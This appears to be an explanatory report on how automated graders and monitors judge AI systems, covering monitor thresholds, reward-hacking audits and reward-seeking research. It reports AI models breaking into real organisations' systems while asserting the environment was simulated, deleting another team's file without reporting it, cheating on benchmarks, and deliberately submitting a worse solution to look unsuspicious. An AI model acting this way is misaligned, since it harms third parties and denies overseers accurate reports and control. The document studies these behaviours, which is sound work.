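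Mismatches between formal proofs and papers seem to be common, both in how the problem is stated and in the argument. Cole (2026) reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich found inconsistencies in work from OpenAI, the company Axiom Math and others. The group built a tool, HumanLean, to make formal proofs easier to compare with papers, and reviewers found no mismatches in the nine papers it was tried on. Leonardo de Moura, a co-founder of the organisation that develops Lean, considers mistakes in stating a problem serious but worries less about differences in the argument if the solution holds. He also questioned whether another AI tool was the answer.

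### Why these arguments often end

An argument about a misstated problem is usually short. The statement is public and often only a few lines long, so a critic can point to the faulty line, and one correction fixes it for everyone. A successful appeal to a social media platform may restore only one post. Mathematicians also don't treat the machine's version as the definition, whereas Umpire Scorecards did so with baseball's new strike zone. If the Lean file allows zeros in Fermat's Last Theorem, everyone agrees the file is wrong.

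Publishing a formal statement does no harm, since knowing what to prove does not help anyone fake a proof, but publishing a benchmark's tests and solutions can ruin the benchmark because models may memorise them. If its creators keep them private, critics cannot inspect them and have to take them on trust. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks, where it would be harder for an outsider to find a test that demands a function name the task never states. Correcting a benchmark also changes what a score means, so old and new results are no longer comparable.

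Access to computing power can also limit who is able to check a proof. Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long. The company asked the mathematician who wrote the Xena post to examine it, but the mathematician ran out of computer memory and could not confirm anything until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores.

Some statements are also too long to read at a glance. Axiom Math's system proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding the formal statement means checking about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. If the list had left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false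 and Lean should have rejected every proof. But if a definition were too broad, the theorem could become easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

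## What happens when automated judges monitor and train AI systems?

Developers can't write most of what they want from an AI system as a theorem for Lean to check. They want it to tell the truth, follow its instructions and refuse to help build weapons. It also produces far more text than people could read. So they use software, often another language model, to judge it at three stages.

| Stage | What the software judges | What happens next |
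|---|---|---|
| Training | Practice answers | The model becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well |
| Testing before release | Attempts at set tasks | The developer decides whether to release the model, and outsiders compare it with others |
| Use | Real conversations and actions | The software blocks an action, alerts a person or closes an account |

A grader is software that scores answers, and the score it gives in training is called the reward. A monitor watches behaviour and flags cases for action or review.

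### Where to set a monitor's threshold

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 transcripts of what a model wrote and did, and 1,000 of them show serious misuse. The monitor scores each transcript, and the developer can choose between two thresholds.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad transcripts flagged | 90% | 70% |
| Share of harmless transcripts flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
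| True flags | 900 | 700 |
| False flags | 9,990 | 999 |
| Bad transcripts missed | 100 | 300 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 41% |

The looser threshold catches 200 more bad transcripts but adds 8,991 false flags, about 45 for each extra bad transcript caught. It is the better choice if missing a bad transcript does more than about 45 times as much harm as a false flag, but the table doesn't show whether it does.

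Which threshold is better depends partly on what happens after a transcript is flagged. If a person spends five minutes on each flagged transcript, the looser threshold requires about 900 hours of work and the stricter one about 140. A developer worried about biological weapons might willingly accept the extra work. If a flag closes the user's account automatically, the looser threshold could shut out thousands of people who did nothing wrong.

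Even if the monitor's error rates stay the same, the share of correct flags also depends on how common misuse is. If only 100 of the million transcripts were bad, the looser threshold would give 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of flags would be correct.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. It later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the review had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

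Finding the four known incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that missed 30% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time.

### Banned accounts

An AI developer's counts of account bans and appeals are as easy to misread as those of social media platforms. Wrongly banned users may not bother to appeal, because switching to another company's chatbot is easier than leaving YouTube. A low number of appeals is therefore even weaker evidence that users accept the bans than it is on YouTube.

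Counts of bans and appeals also don't show whether software or a person closed each account, whether a person read each appeal, or how many harmful users the monitor missed. A developer could answer the first two questions from its own records, but to answer the third it would have to check accounts the monitor hadn't flagged.

### What counts as cheating?

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Part of it ranks 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

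Gray Swan counts a model as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, a model that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Some people would call that careless rather than dishonest, since the model did free up the space.

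That disagreement matters more for some models than for others. Each model's rate is its average over 25 scenarios, so one scenario can add up to four percentage points. The decision to count a single scenario could therefore account for the whole 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It could not explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8%, which requires cheating in at least 16 scenarios.

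Outsiders cannot review the scenarios and decide for themselves because Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data.

The choice of what to count matters even more in audits of Cybench, a benchmark on which models try to break into practice systems. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three of these audits. NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found it in 37.1% of successful attempts.

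Part of this gap comes from different denominators. Kouremetis's models passed 41.5% of their attempts but only 26.1% without cheating, so they passed 15.4% of all attempts by cheating. That is still about 50 times NIST's figure. The two audits also covered different models and used different methods, and NIST warned that its figures show what its tool detected rather than how often any model cheats.

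Kouremetis calls the higher figure the "ground truth", but it also depends on a definition. The models often searched the internet for published solutions, and nobody had told them not to in the runs that produced the 37.1%.

Models also cheat when the rules are clear. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model that cheats can appear to have a skill it lacks. Kouremetis found that cheating had inflated some models' scores up to fivefold.

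Cheating on small tasks may predict worse behavior, as *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) argues. InternetUA mentions some support from an August 2026 Anthropic study, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

### When the model says it is only a simulation

The transcripts of the four break-ins recorded what the models had done, which left little to dispute about the facts, but it was hard to decide what to call those actions. Each model's task was to retrieve a secret from a machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

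Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly stated in its written reasoning that none of this was real.

In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it changed its verdict to misalignment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and had been reckless about possible harm.

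Researchers got the main new evidence by restarting a model from a point in the original transcript, editing the evidence it saw and checking whether its actions changed. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the target was fake, stronger signs of a real target should have stopped it. It acknowledged possible harm more often, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

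The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A third model had originally stopped as soon as it realised the target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

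McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, instead blames a failure to contain the models. An analyst in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* stresses that the break-ins would not have happened without prompting. Neither view contradicts the verdict of misalignment. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but it also wants Claude to behave well when isolation fails.

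The UK institute reported an incident of its own in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A misconfigured connection therefore doesn't explain every case either.

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The experiment therefore cannot show what they would do on the real internet.

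Anthropic was also judging its own product, although its revised verdict was less favourable to the company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

A model's statements can also mislead an automated judge. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they treated its statement that the environment was simulated as true. Unlike Hawk-Eye, these monitors rely heavily on text written by the model they are judging. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

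### Training spreads habits nobody scored

Training uses an automated grader's scores to change a model directly, until it behaves in ways that score better. This is the main difference from sport, where baseball players adapted to the automated strike zone but decided for themselves what to change. Training can also spread habits that the grader did not assess.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 20 of them in a confident tone. The grader gives one point for a correct answer and ignores the tone. Of the confident answers, 15 are correct, and so are 40 of the other 80. If training makes each answer's future share proportional to its points, the share of confident answers will rise from 20% to 27% (15 of 55).

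Biologists use the Price equation to describe how natural selection changes traits. In its simplest form, it also covers this case:

change in the trait's share = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the reward and the trait vary together. Here, 55% of the answers are correct, 20% are confident and 15% are both, so the covariance is 0.15 − 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.04. Dividing 0.04 by the average reward of 0.55 gives a rise of 7.3 percentage points.

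*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates this effect. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, but the researchers correlated a second trait with that quality. The second trait became more common when its correlation with reward was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

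In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), they checked it on several training methods and models and hope measurements will replace some of the verbal arguments about why models become misaligned.

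*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward, meaning that it works out what its grader wants and aims for that. If a developer spreads 10,000 practice attempts over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in about 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds of task, the same trick can earn reward in only about 10. Working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. In a mathematical toy model, this strategy could become dominant even if it was very rare at the start, as long as the training was varied enough.

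A toy model cannot show that this happens in real systems. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as far from certain that models will develop such motives. It mentions inoculation prompting, which narrows the gap between what developers ask for in training and what the grader rewards.

### Does the model follow its developer or its grader?

A model that does what its developer wants and a model that does what its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them:

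1. The researchers invent a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model writes about 4,600 documents on each authority's preference, in the form of news articles, memos and so on. The documents describe what the authorities want but not how AI models behave.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents.
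4. They train another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
5. Both copies do the same tasks. If the model is reward-seeking, its behaviour will follow the grader's preference when the preferences swap.

Using two authorities is essential because, if the documents described only the grader's preference for a certain style of code, a helpful model might infer that users share it.

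The researchers also checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The preferences were about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little, so later versions had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

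In another test, on honesty, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the earlier version and multiplied them by about 68 in the later one. The later version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the larger change was the fall to 9%. It could keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

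Cheating and reward-seeking also seem to be linked. After researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model with its own training, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that such training always produces reward-seekers. Safety training, which the o3 versions lacked, might also change the result.

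### Who notices when the grader is wrong?

Tennis players usually know when a bad call has lost them a point. When a grader marks down a correct answer, the model doesn't object, and training makes it less likely to answer that way again, so the absence of objections doesn't show whether the grader was right.

The opposite mistake, giving full marks to a bad answer, is even harder to notice because nobody involved loses anything at the time. The harm may come months later, to a user who never learns that a grader approved this kind of answer, so a developer who waited for complaints would find few of these errors.

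When detected cheating falls, the model may have stopped cheating or become harder to catch. Højmark and colleagues cite an episode in which a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers and then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Openly rejecting a cheat doesn't always stop other agents from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents that could see one another's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In a test that changed only the label on the cheat, most agents copied it even when it was marked "rejected". The rejected work had shown them a method they might not have thought of.

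### Which remedies carry over?

Random human checks worked well for the Texas essays because people rescored a tenth of the answers and could compare the scores. They work less well when the problem is rare. In the example of a million transcripts, the looser threshold leaves 100 bad transcripts among 989,110 unflagged ones. People who read 10,000 of these at random would find about one bad transcript.

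Checking only flagged cases takes much less work than checking all of them, but it reveals only false positives. NIST had people confirm every case of cheating that it reported, and warned that its tool could still have missed some. When cheating is common, people can look for misses too, as Kouremetis did by having all 1,518 attempts audited individually.

Testers can also plant cases whose answer they already know. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to programming tasks, designed so that software can reliably detect when a model takes one. Detection therefore doesn't depend on human inspectors or LLM judges, both of which can be wrong. A developer could check a monitor in the same way. If it caught 180 of 200 planted cases, its catch rate for cases of that kind would be about 90%, give or take four points. Its catch rate for cheats that nobody thought of planting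 could be much lower.

Publishing a monitor's thresholds would let users and outside experts debate the trade-off between missed cases and false flags. There seems to be no experiment on whether this reduces disputes. The closest evidence comes from telling models the rules. Kouremetis gave models a detailed list of forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, and their tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the warnings, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. A precise account of what the grader checks may also show a reward-seeking model what it can ignore.

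Appeals can help people. A banned user can supply missing context, and a developer that thinks its model ranks too low can report an error to Gray Swan. Asking the model itself seems less promising. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the break-in, its answers were inconsistent, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see them. A slower review of the same transcripts was more useful, since it led Anthropic to change its verdict, but this is only one case, and no appeal prompted the review.

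A model may learn the weaknesses of the grader that trains it, and testing it with a different grader addresses this problem. Suppose 100 bad answers get past the training grader. The same grader would probably pass them all again in testing, while a different one that missed only 10% of them would catch 90. But if both graders are similar language models, they may miss the same answers.

A separate grader also helps less if the model can tell it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences openly, GPT-5.5 recognised the contrast as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. A tester who saw only that code would have concluded that the model puts users first. This is one reason the researchers taught o3 about its grader through thousands of documents instead of stating the preference in the prompt.
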